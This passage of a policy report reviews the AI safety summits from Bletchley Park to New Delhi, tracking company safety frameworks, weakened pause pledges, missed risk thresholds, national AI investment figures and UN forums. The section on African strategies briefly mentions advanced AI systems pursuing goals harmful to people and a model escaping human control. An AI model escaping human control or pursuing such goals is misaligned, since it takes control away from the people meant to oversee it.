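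Those scores are low, but the test is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

The frameworks' weakest parts include those most important to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, although the companies had promised thresholds that people could check. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause, and it is unclear who could order one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

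Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the companies had written down, and a company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The team also used a standard that SaferAI's own researchers had helped develop, so a different group might have weighted the same gaps differently. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, which makes the scores easier to challenge.

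#### Whether companies follow them

Anthropic and Meta say they have put most of their frameworks into practice, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still doing so. Much of this comes from the companies' own survey answers, which outsiders have little way to verify.

The evidence on changes to the frameworks is better because the documents are public. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's seven reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", as Axios put it in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but the reviewers were outside experts and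 the finding concerns published text.

Anthropic's policy shows how quickly these documents change. METR's *Published company policies* lists the first version in September 2023 and a second major version in October 2024. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute criticises it for retreating from the pause commitment. Anthropic had published three more versions by the end of May.

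Such changes may violate one part of the Seoul promise but be allowed by another. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for competition. A company that would carry on because a rival is doing so has abandoned the substance of that promise. But the text also allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is a breach on either reading.

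Laws now require some of what the summits left voluntary. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have to give EU regulators a framework even though it has not published one.

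### The risk thresholds that never came

Governments at the Seoul summit were also to propose shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

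The companies' thresholds were supposed to fit with those set by governments. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should take advice from their home governments and align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements. If governments had agreed on even a rough threshold for a risk such as AI help with biological weapons, reviewers could have compared every company's framework with it. Without one, each company set its own threshold and could change it later.

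Governments adopted no shared thresholds at the Paris or New Delhi summits and set no new date for them, though officials may have exchanged drafts in private. The EU and 20 countries raised the idea of thresholds again in September 2026, which suggests that the work planned in Seoul had not succeeded.

Several things probably contributed to the failure. The promise named no lead government and no office to write a first draft, and responsibility for the next summit passed to France, whose envoy did not believe in catastrophic risks. The subject is also hard, because governments would have had to agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, what level was too high, and what should happen when a model reached it. Chinese officials took part in the Seoul discussions, according to the UK government, but China did not endorse the statement, so covering Chinese companies would have required further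 negotiation.

### What came out of Paris

The two main practical projects from Paris were a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory for AI's energy use. The platform, a foundation called Current AI, started with about $400 million in pledges from governments, philanthropies and companies. The International Energy Agency opened the energy observatory in April 2025, two months after the summit.

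France and its partners therefore did set up what they had announced. The projects' success is harder to judge because neither had a target, such as a number of public datasets or a reduction in energy use. Governments can learn from an observatory how much electricity data centres use, but it does not require anyone to use less. The platform can change things more directly because it can fund tools that companies have little reason to build.

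### New Delhi, ten months later

AI companies made new promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. There are two commitments:

- **Usage data:** publish anonymous, combined figures on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
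- **Evaluation in many languages:** test how well models work across languages and cultural settings.

Fortune (2026) calls the commitments on language tests and usage figures "a pair of safety commitments", but unlike the Seoul commitments, they don't require a company to set a danger threshold or hold back a model. The language tests do relate to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language, and a medical chatbot that misunderstands Hindi can hurt someone. The usage figures are mainly about the economy.

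In April 2026, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues welcomed the language commitment in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* as the first of its kind and a clear, though non-binding, requirement, and credited years of research and campaigning for it. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes the aims of both promises but mentions no deadline, so nobody can say a company is late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 of how people use their products, so under the usage promise they had to continue something they were already doing.

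The governments' projects from New Delhi have mostly not gone beyond written documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official collection, includes the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons and guiding principles on skills. According to *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, 22 countries signed the charter, about a quarter of the 90 that took note of it in the declaration. Twenty-four countries endorsed the principles on skills, and 20 countries and UNICEF joined an alliance on inclusion.

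CPPR sees an advantage in this "opt-in approach" because nearly 100 countries could take part without accepting a common binding text. The weakness is that a government can sign the charter without lending anyone a chip or a dataset. In the declaration, India's Ministry of External Affairs describes the charter as "voluntary and non-binding". The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that others could copy, is also voluntary.

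The success of the Trusted AI Commons and the Global AI Impact Commons will depend on whether users such as hospitals and small regulators find anything useful in them. The Geneva summit will be the first at which governments could ask India for figures on this.

### Would it have happened without the summits?

Some of this would clearly have happened without the summits. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and the first company tried one that September, two months before the Bletchley Park summit. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, which drew on those frameworks. At Seoul, these three companies made a public promise of what was already their policy.

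The summit probably made more difference to the other seven original signatories on METR's early list: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Some might have copied the leaders anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for regulation. But they had a specific document to publish by a deadline, and several would have found it awkward to arrive in Paris without having done so.

Governments can also get voluntary promises from companies without a summit. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on eight promises from 2023, based on the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. These scores aren't comparable with SaferAI's because the two teams used different tests, but both teams found large differences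 between companies that had made the same promises.

In September 2026 six American companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House, again without formal enforcement, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Seoul summit added companies from outside the United States. Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi both published safety frameworks, which an American president would have had little reason to ask them for.

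The institutes also had domestic support. The American one was part of President Biden's AI policy, and Britain wanted a role in AI safety. Their network seems to have depended more on the summits, where the same leaders met twice in seven months and could announce first the institutes and then a plan to connect them. The scientific report depended even more on the Bletchley Park summit, because many governments, including some that rarely cooperate on technology, had to nominate experts to a single panel.

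Summits give people a deadline to finish something they can announce. Bengio's team published shortly before each summit, and four companies joined the Seoul commitments in the last days before Paris. The deadline did less to ensure that the companies kept those commitments. Of the four, Nvidia and Magic have safety frameworks on METR's list, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not published any nine months after signing.

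Deadlines also work best when someone checks afterwards whether they were met. France scheduled no such check at the Paris summit, so a company that missed the deadline could attend without explaining why. The thresholds had a deadline too, but no single government would take the blame for missing it. Velasco and colleagues also attribute the summits' limited long-term effect on policy to their informality.

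### The promises and their results

| Promise | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park:** test frontier models before and after release | None | Partly kept. Britain tests many models early, but only with the consent of companies and, in practice, the US government | Mint, NDTV Profit |
| **Bletchley Park:** build public testing capacity | For Britain, in time for the models of 2024 | Kept. Several institutes exist, some with new names and wider missions | Atlantic Council, Capacity Media |
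| **Bletchley Park:** produce an international scientific report | No fixed date at first, later tied to the summits | Kept. One interim version and two full editions | Bengio and colleagues |
| **Seoul:** connect the institutes in a network | None | Kept. Ten members, new name since December 2025, no common standard announced at that point | DSIT |
| **Seoul:** companies publish safety frameworks | Paris summit, February 2025 | Partly kept. Probably ten of the original 16 at most were on time, and 12 of 20 signatories had one by late 2025 | METR, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* |
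| **Seoul:** companies hold back models whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds | Continuing | Weakened. Four leading companies have diluted or dropped promises to pause | Future of Life Institute |
| **Seoul:** governments propose shared risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit | Missed. Neither later declaration contains any | Paris and New Delhi declarations |
| **Paris:** set up a platform for public-interest AI | None | Kept. The foundation exists, but had no measurable target | Paris statement |
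| **Paris:** set up an observatory for AI's energy use | None | Kept. It opened in April 2025 | International Energy Agency |
| **New Delhi:** companies publish usage data | None | Open. Some already did so before the summit | Fortune, IANS |
| **New Delhi:** companies evaluate models in many languages | None | Open. The promise has no date to measure it against | Bhatia and colleagues |
| **New Delhi:** widen access through a charter | None | 22 countries signed, without binding duties | CPPR |
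| **New Delhi:** create shared platforms for AI uses and safety tools | None | Early stage. A framework exists for the safety tools, and both platforms are voluntary | IndiaAI, India's Ministry of External Affairs |

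## How do summits relate to national AI strategies and national AI events?

Hosts have used AI summits to advertise their national AI strategies more often than they have changed those strategies to match a declaration. Macron announced a new phase of France's strategy in Paris, and India's IT minister announced a new phase of India's in New Delhi. Both summits also produced very large investment totals, but these were mostly private money that companies plan to spend over many years, and some of it was not new.

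| Host | Public money | Private pledges at the summit | Promised earlier | Progress since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million for an AI taskforce | Not a main feature | The whole £100 million | The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute |
| France | €1.1 billion for 2023–25 | €109 billion | Part of Amazon's pledge, among others | 35% of the public money used by June 2025, and grid connections secured for about a fifth of the power that data-centre projects want |
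| India | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years | $200–250 billion, depending on the count | The public money, and $17.5 billion from Microsoft | Less than a fifth of the public money budgeted for the first three years, and early data-centre spending by the companies |

South Korea is missing from the table because its main national step was a law.

### Britain: a summit that redirected a budget

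Rishi Sunak's government started 2023 with a plan for growth. In a white paper that March, it proposed leaving existing regulators to oversee how people use AI and said it was premature to regulate the large language models behind chatbots. It also set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and encourage the broad adoption of safe and reliable models.

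The priorities changed within three months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced the summit in June. The government turned the taskforce towards safety under a new head, Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. So the government had first announced the best-known public spending connected with Bletchley Park largely for building and adopting AI. The summit was probably only part of the reason for the change, because open letters from researchers had also alarmed ministers and parliament that spring.

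The summit had less effect on British law. Shortly before it opened, Sunak said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but kept its existing approach for the time being.

Labour promised such rules in its manifesto for the July 2024 election. Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" after Bletchley Park, but he moved cautiously as technology secretary. He pointed out that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had still not legislated, possibly because it feared losing American investment.

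The UK's Labour government acted much faster on adoption. Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley Park, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. The plan makes 50 recommendations in areas such as computing infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in public services, and the government accepted nearly all of them. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 while limiting its own freedom to raise taxes or borrow, which made AI an attractive way to improve services cheaply. The Tony Blair Institute estimated the possible savings at up to £40 billion a year. The government also continued to support the safety institute's tests.

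Commitments made at a summit could still become part of British law. Ritchie and colleagues recommend that a future regulator build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, since many developers already do much of what those require. Britain is a fairly small market, and a company might leave rather than follow rules that exist nowhere else, but it is harder for a company to reject rules it has already accepted in public.

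### South Korea: a law seven months later

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title mentions both the development of AI and the creation of trust. Much of it supports the industry, for instance with data centres, training data and aid for small firms. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending, and to take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year.

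South Korea's AI law resembles the Seoul Declaration in combining safety and innovation, but it can't have originated with the summit, because members of the National Assembly had been introducing AI bills since 2020. An earlier version lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 29 May 2024, one week after the summit, so the publicity from hosting was not enough to get it passed.

The Seoul summit is more closely linked to South Korea's AI safety institute. Leaders at the summit supported creating such institutes, South Korea opened its own that November, and the Act gave it a legal basis. A voluntary declaration seems to have helped most where officials already wanted to act and needed a reason to do so soon.

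### France: €109 billion of other people's money

France's AI strategy began in 2018, seven years before the Paris summit. The Cour des comptes, the country's public auditor, reviewed it in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). From 2018 to 2022 the state spent about €1.3 billion, mainly on research. For 2023 to 2025 it planned to spend €1.1 billion, a third less than ministers had first announced, on spreading AI through the economy. By 30 June 2025 it had used only 35% of that sum, about €385 million. Macron announced a third phase of the strategy at the summit in February 2025, and officials worked out its contents over the following months.

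The auditors credited the strategy with success in research and start-ups. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and it had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021. The auditors were much less impressed by the spread of AI beyond specialists. Support for ordinary companies adopting AI had been very modest, and education and public administration had fallen behind. France hosted a summit about putting AI to use when broad deployment was the weakest part of its own policy.

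In the speech published by Vie publique, the French government's public information site, Macron said the €109 billion that made headlines was private investment, foreign and French, which companies had "confirmed" for the occasion. CEPA calls it "France's €109 billion commitment", which could lead readers to think the state was paying. The sum is about a hundred times what the state had planned to spend on AI over three years.

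Some of the confirmed pledges were old. The Reuters list compiled by Pineau and colleagues includes Amazon, which had already promised more than €1.2 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, Macron's yearly event for investors. Other entries were upper limits. Data-centre company Digital Realty's total could reach €6 billion, and money from the United Arab Emirates could reach €50 billion in the years ahead, nearly half of the headline figure.

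Sixteen months later, the size of the Emirati project was clearer. MGX, an Emirati fund, plans a campus near Paris with partners including Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. Alliancy's *La France s'impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d'IA* (2026) puts the first phase at €7.5–8.5 billion. That phase, the only part defined so far, is less than a fifth of the original figure, though later phases may bring the total closer to it.

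Electricity is a better measure of progress than money, since a data centre can't run without a grid connection. In January 2026 the French government estimated that data centre projects were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of power, nearly half the capacity of France's nuclear plants, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires*. Only 5.8 gigawatts of that was for projects with a secured site and a commitment to connect them.

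Even that would be a huge expansion, since French data centres had a total capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Key4biz's *Indipendenza digitale, la Francia ci prova. E l’Italia?* The article also reports that one of the largest projects, by the Canadian investor Brookfield in northern France, is not expected to have power before 2029. Macron leaves office in 2027, so it will become clear only under a later president how many of the pledged projects are built.

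### India: the mission and the pledges

India's cabinet approved its main public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, almost two years before the New Delhi summit. The programme has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion). The largest share, ₹4,563 crore (about ₹46 billion), is for computing power. Private companies supply the chips, and the government subsidises start-ups and researchers who use them.

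Spending has been slow. Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026), from an Indian policy institute, shows that the responsible ministry spent ₹19 crore in the financial year 2024–25. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the next year, later cut this to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the ministry spends both the reduced budget and the 2026–27 allocation in full, it will have used about ₹1,820 crore by March 2027, less than 18% of the five-year total after three of the five years.

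MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) gives a higher figure of roughly ₹1,100 crore spent by February 2026, more than 85% of it on computing subsidies. This is hard to reconcile with the budget, which totals only ₹819 crore for the two years up to March 2026. The website veda.ng cites a reply to parliament saying that the mission had received 3.9% of the total in cash by early February, or about ₹400 crore. The higher figure may include subsidies that officials had approved but not yet paid.

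#### How large were the pledges?

On 20 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had attracted more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). Ten days later, an official statement put the total at over $200 billion, according to Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) put pledges at $240 billion. Each figure is roughly 200 times the IndiaAI Mission's public budget.

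Two Indian conglomerates promised most of the money: Reliance $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spread their spending evenly, they would invest about $50 billion in the first two years. Yet Vaishnaw expects more than $200 billion within two years, according to an Indian government paper from the summit, published by PIB. That would require either much faster spending by Reliance and Adani or a great deal of money from other companies.

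Adani also projected a $250 billion "AI infrastructure ecosystem" in India, which is easy to confuse with the minister's total. Adani's figure includes $150 billion that its own investment was supposed to trigger in related industries, according to the list of deals carried by WDEZ, an American radio station.

Some of the foreign companies' announcements repeated earlier commitments. Microsoft told the summit it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global Majority by 2030, but according to Fortune, it had already committed $17.5 billion of this to India the year before. By July 2026, global technology companies had committed nearly $80 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India over several years, according to IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). This total overlaps with the summit pledges, so adding the two would count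 some projects twice.

#### What companies have spent

Mint's *Adani outpaces India’s biggest business houses in data centre investments* uses company filings to show how much Indian companies have invested so far. By October 2026, Adani Enterprises had put about ₹8,379 crore, a little under $1 billion, into its data-centre joint venture since 2021. Airtel, Reliance and Tata had together invested at least ₹4,673 crore in theirs. These sums don't directly measure spending on the pledges, because most of the money was probably invested before the summit and joint ventures can also borrow or get money from their partners. Still, Adani's investment over five years equals less than 1% of what it promised for the next nine years.

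*AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that private investment in AI in India more than tripled in 2025 to $4.1 billion, but only 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States. Building data centres will not by itself raise that share, since the owners can rent their computers to customers anywhere.

#### From the summit back to policy

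At the end of the summit, Vaishnaw said India was ready for the next phase of its AI mission, with more advanced models, more computing power, stronger safety frameworks and more international cooperation (*AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes*, Outlook Business, 2026). The most concrete announcement was that the country's subsidised computing pool would get 20,000 more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI (*India's $200B AI Boom*, 2026).

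The pool grew from about 38,000 chips at the time of the summit to more than 45,000 by June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). By August, 237 projects had used it. In November the government presented three Indian models developed under the mission, the largest designed for mathematics, coding and reasoning. All this is part of a programme that the cabinet approved long before the summit, so the summit probably contributed only the extra chips and political attention.

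India has also begun to reconsider regulation. In October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days on safety and security, skills, inclusion and ways to limit harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. These subjects closely match the summit's themes, but the same ministry was responsible for both, and he did not present the paper as implementing the declaration. He expected industry to do most of the regulating and said a law alone could not be enough.

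### The United States: a guest with its own strategy

The United States has never hosted a summit in the series, but has used two of them to promote its own plans. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, Donald Trump joined technology executives to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in American data centres over four years. The French total therefore invited immediate comparison with Stargate. CEPA wrongly places Stargate after the Paris summit, which makes the American sum look like a response to the French one.

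JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit gave other governments an early look at the Trump administration's AI policy. He called on their countries to choose American AI while officials in Washington were still reviewing Joe Biden's AI policy. Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with three parts covering faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump issued an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems the same day.

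Michael Kratsios put the export policy into practice a year later with the offers he made in New Delhi. The offers suit India's strategy as well as America's, because the Indian government wants computing power quickly and still relies on imported chips. But they fit poorly with India's goal of depending less on foreign suppliers.

The American speeches covered less than the strategy they promoted. A visiting government chooses which parts of its national strategy to present at a summit, and the American government chose the parts it could sell. The Action Plan also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with weapons, which a listener would not expect from Kratsios's attack on "speculative risks."

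CEPA expects later agendas to depend on countries that can offer others computing power, training and finance. Few governments can do that. Most African governments come to summits seeking these resources, and their national AI strategies reflect this.

### What African governments put in their strategies

The best evidence on African priorities comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026). It draws on the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union that were available by mid-2026, and on 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by ten governments and the Union from 2023 to 2026.

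The researchers read each document in full and graded it by hand. They graded the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the plans were about institutions and enforcement. They sorted governments into three groups by how their leaders and ministers spoke: "development champions", who mostly talk about growth; "governance advocates", who stress ethics and rules; and "strategic balancers", who do both. They decided against using software to classify the texts because they judged the collection too small and too varied.

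All fourteen strategies scored "high" on development, but their safety scores varied. Nigeria and Morocco scored "high" on safety, while six countries (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) scored "low". The other five countries and the African Union were in between.

Even the high scores mostly reflect what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased decisions, privacy breaches and lost jobs, which come from AI systems already in use. "Structural" risks receive little attention. These include AI-enabled power in the hands of a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Nigeria's "high" score rests partly on a formal framework for assessing risk, so it does not mean Nigeria was preparing for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

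Some governments also expressed less concern about safety in their speeches and statements than in their strategies. Of the nine countries in both collections, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda scored lower on safety in their speeches and statements, South Africa scored higher, and the other four scored the same. Ethiopia had the largest drop, from "medium-high" to "low". Ministers who want to attract investors have a reason to leave risks out of their speeches.

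These grades deserve some caution because they rest on the judgement of two researchers, who do not report a check by independent graders. The researchers left out some documents because of language, and a strategy can promise more than a government can do. The sample also covers only the more active governments, as most African countries have no AI strategy. Iluobe and Selvan expect the neglect of safety to be worse elsewhere, which is plausible but untested.

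#### Did they sign what they planned?

The table compares safety scores with endorsements for the six countries in the study that endorsed the Paris statement.

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Bletchley Park | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Morocco | High | High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Yes | Yes | No |
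| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senegal | Low | Not included | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | No | Yes | No |

The New Delhi declaration fits the national strategies well, since every government in the study put development first. But a country's concern about safety does not predict whether it endorsed the declaration. Morocco, the most cautious country in the study, endorsed it, and so did Senegal, one of the least cautious. Nigeria and South Africa did not, although their strategies also put development first.

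The Bletchley Declaration matches the strategies of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda much less closely. All three countries endorsed its warning of catastrophic harm, but such harm plays little part in their strategies. Timing partly explains this for Rwanda, whose government adopted its AI policy in April 2023, before the summit. Kenya published its strategy in March 2025, well after the summit, but concentrated on foreign control of data, lost jobs and the power of large platforms.

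Iluobe and Selvan argue that poorer countries cannot put off work on AI safety. Disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already problems in Africa, and a government that builds its services on foreign systems now will find them hard to replace. Their argument is strongest for these harms, which a national regulator can address. If a model escaped human control, a national strategy in Senegal or Zambia could do little beyond supporting international action, so it makes sense to look at what these governments endorse abroad as well as what they plan at home.

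### National and regional AI events

Many governments now hold their own AI events, where they don't have to negotiate a text with the United States or China. The hosts of events in Kigali, Shanghai and France have used that freedom in very different ways.

#### Kigali, April 2025

Rwanda held the Global AI Summit on Africa with the World Economic Forum on 3 and 4 April 2025. More than 1,000 people attended, including heads of state, ministers, investors and representatives of technology companies. The official theme was AI and Africa's "demographic dividend", the economic gain a country can expect from a large young workforce, so the event was about jobs and skills from the start.

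Most African governments endorsed the declaration there. Its three aims are to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to make Africa a leader in ethical and trustworthy adoption, and to develop and govern AI responsibly. The commitments cover seven areas: talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and cooperation between institutions. Only governance is mainly about managing risk. African governments meeting on their own therefore struck much the same balance as the later global summit in New Delhi, where secure and trusted AI was one of seven themes.

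The best-known figure from Kigali was $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund. The declaration says the fund would be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources, so the figure was a target, and the full amount had not been pledged. The Gates Foundation made a much smaller but firmer commitment, agreeing to put $7.5 million into a centre in Rwanda that would help spread AI tools in health, farming and education.

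The programme also followed the host's strategy. Rwanda's AI policy prioritises skills, computing power, data, and adoption by government and business, alongside ethical guidelines. The government presents the country as an AI hub for the continent, and hosting the summit was a way to pursue that ambition.

#### Shanghai, July 2025

China's annual World AI Conference includes a trade fair. In July 2025, more than 800 companies exhibited, and representatives of over 30 countries joined a roundtable on governance. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and called for a better balance between development and security.

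Risk was more prominent there than in Kigali. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers, spoke about how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. The Chinese government also published an action plan on global AI governance, which covers safety as well as infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries.

The exhibition was closer to China's domestic priorities. In August, the government set out its "AI Plus" plan, which has unusually precise goals for broad deployment: more than 70% of the population or market in its target areas should use a new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. At the conference, companies showed the robots and AI agents needed for such a plan, while officials addressed foreign governments about shared rules.

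#### Choose France, 2026

Choose France covers every industry, but AI dominated its technology announcements in 2026. Its most important guests were investors, and the programme concentrated on data centres, computing power and cloud services under French or European control, all of which are part of the national strategy. The auditors had asked for wider use of AI by ordinary firms and public offices, which is harder for a foreign investor to announce.

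The government claimed €93 billion of investment across all industries. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports a larger sum for AI and data centres alone. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes projects from earlier events. Alliancy points out that some announcements only confirmed that projects from the Paris summit were moving into their working phase, and the MGX campus appeared again.

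Most of the total came from a new pledge by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which promised €75 billion for three data centres in northern France. Key4biz, citing the Financial Times, warns that SoftBank may never invest the whole amount, because companies often announce such projects years before they have arranged all the finance. In late November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported another set of announcements on data centres, cloud services and AI infrastructure.

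Risk came up mainly outside the event, among people who live near data-centre sites. Boursorama reports that about thirty groups oppose data-centre projects in France over concerns such as heat, fire and electricity use. In Châteauroux, a town in central France, the mayor welcomes a planned Google centre for the industry and power lines it could bring. A Green regional councillor objects that it would use more electricity than the whole surrounding department, and that welcoming Google contradicts the aim of digital sovereignty. The investments announced alongside the Paris statement will affect them both more directly than its wording.

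## How do the summits fit with the United Nations, the G7 and the G20?

No agreement divides the work between the AI summit series and the other forums, so governments can raise a subject wherever they expect the best reception. In the second half of 2026, they raised severe risks mostly outside the series. During the UN General Assembly, twenty countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier AI. Britain wants the G20 to agree on safeguards in 2027, although G20 ministers had asked for light regulation less than three weeks before the call at the UN. As in the summit series, what each text said depended heavily on which government drafted it.

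| Forum | Who belongs | What it offers | Main weakness on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | All 193 member states | A seat for every government | Agreement among so many is very hard |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | A group small enough for leaders to talk in detail | China, India and the whole Global Majority are outside |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The United States, China, India and Russia in one group | One member can block a text, and most countries are outside |
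| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites | A meeting devoted to AI, with a flexible guest list and promises from companies | Each host starts again with a new agenda |

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN argued that the dialogue was needed because countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say. Every government can take part in the dialogue on equal terms, and no host can exclude a country.

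All 193 member states could attend the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is far more than the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) overstates the turnout when it calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum where all 193 sat at the same table. More than 60 ministers took part, as did over 1,000 companies, campaign groups, universities and other organisations.

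The UN spent six months consulting beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from those who chose to write in, so they don't measure world opinion, but the governments' priority is consistent with the summit declarations, which only governments endorse. The most recent declaration is mostly about access and adoption.

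The dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that AI can do a great deal for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. Co-chairs can write such a summary without any government signing it, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than even a vague declaration.

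The difficulty of getting all UN members to agree is a good reason to avoid a negotiated text. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked in Geneva how the UN could give the Global South real power over the rules for AI. She conceded that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

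The next dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is seven weeks before the Geneva summit, so the Swiss could build on the dialogue's results. Tanner and colleagues point out that the New York session is the last one covered by the dialogue's mandate. The UN has a permanent staff, but this forum can outlast the summit series only if the General Assembly renews it.

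#### The scientific panel

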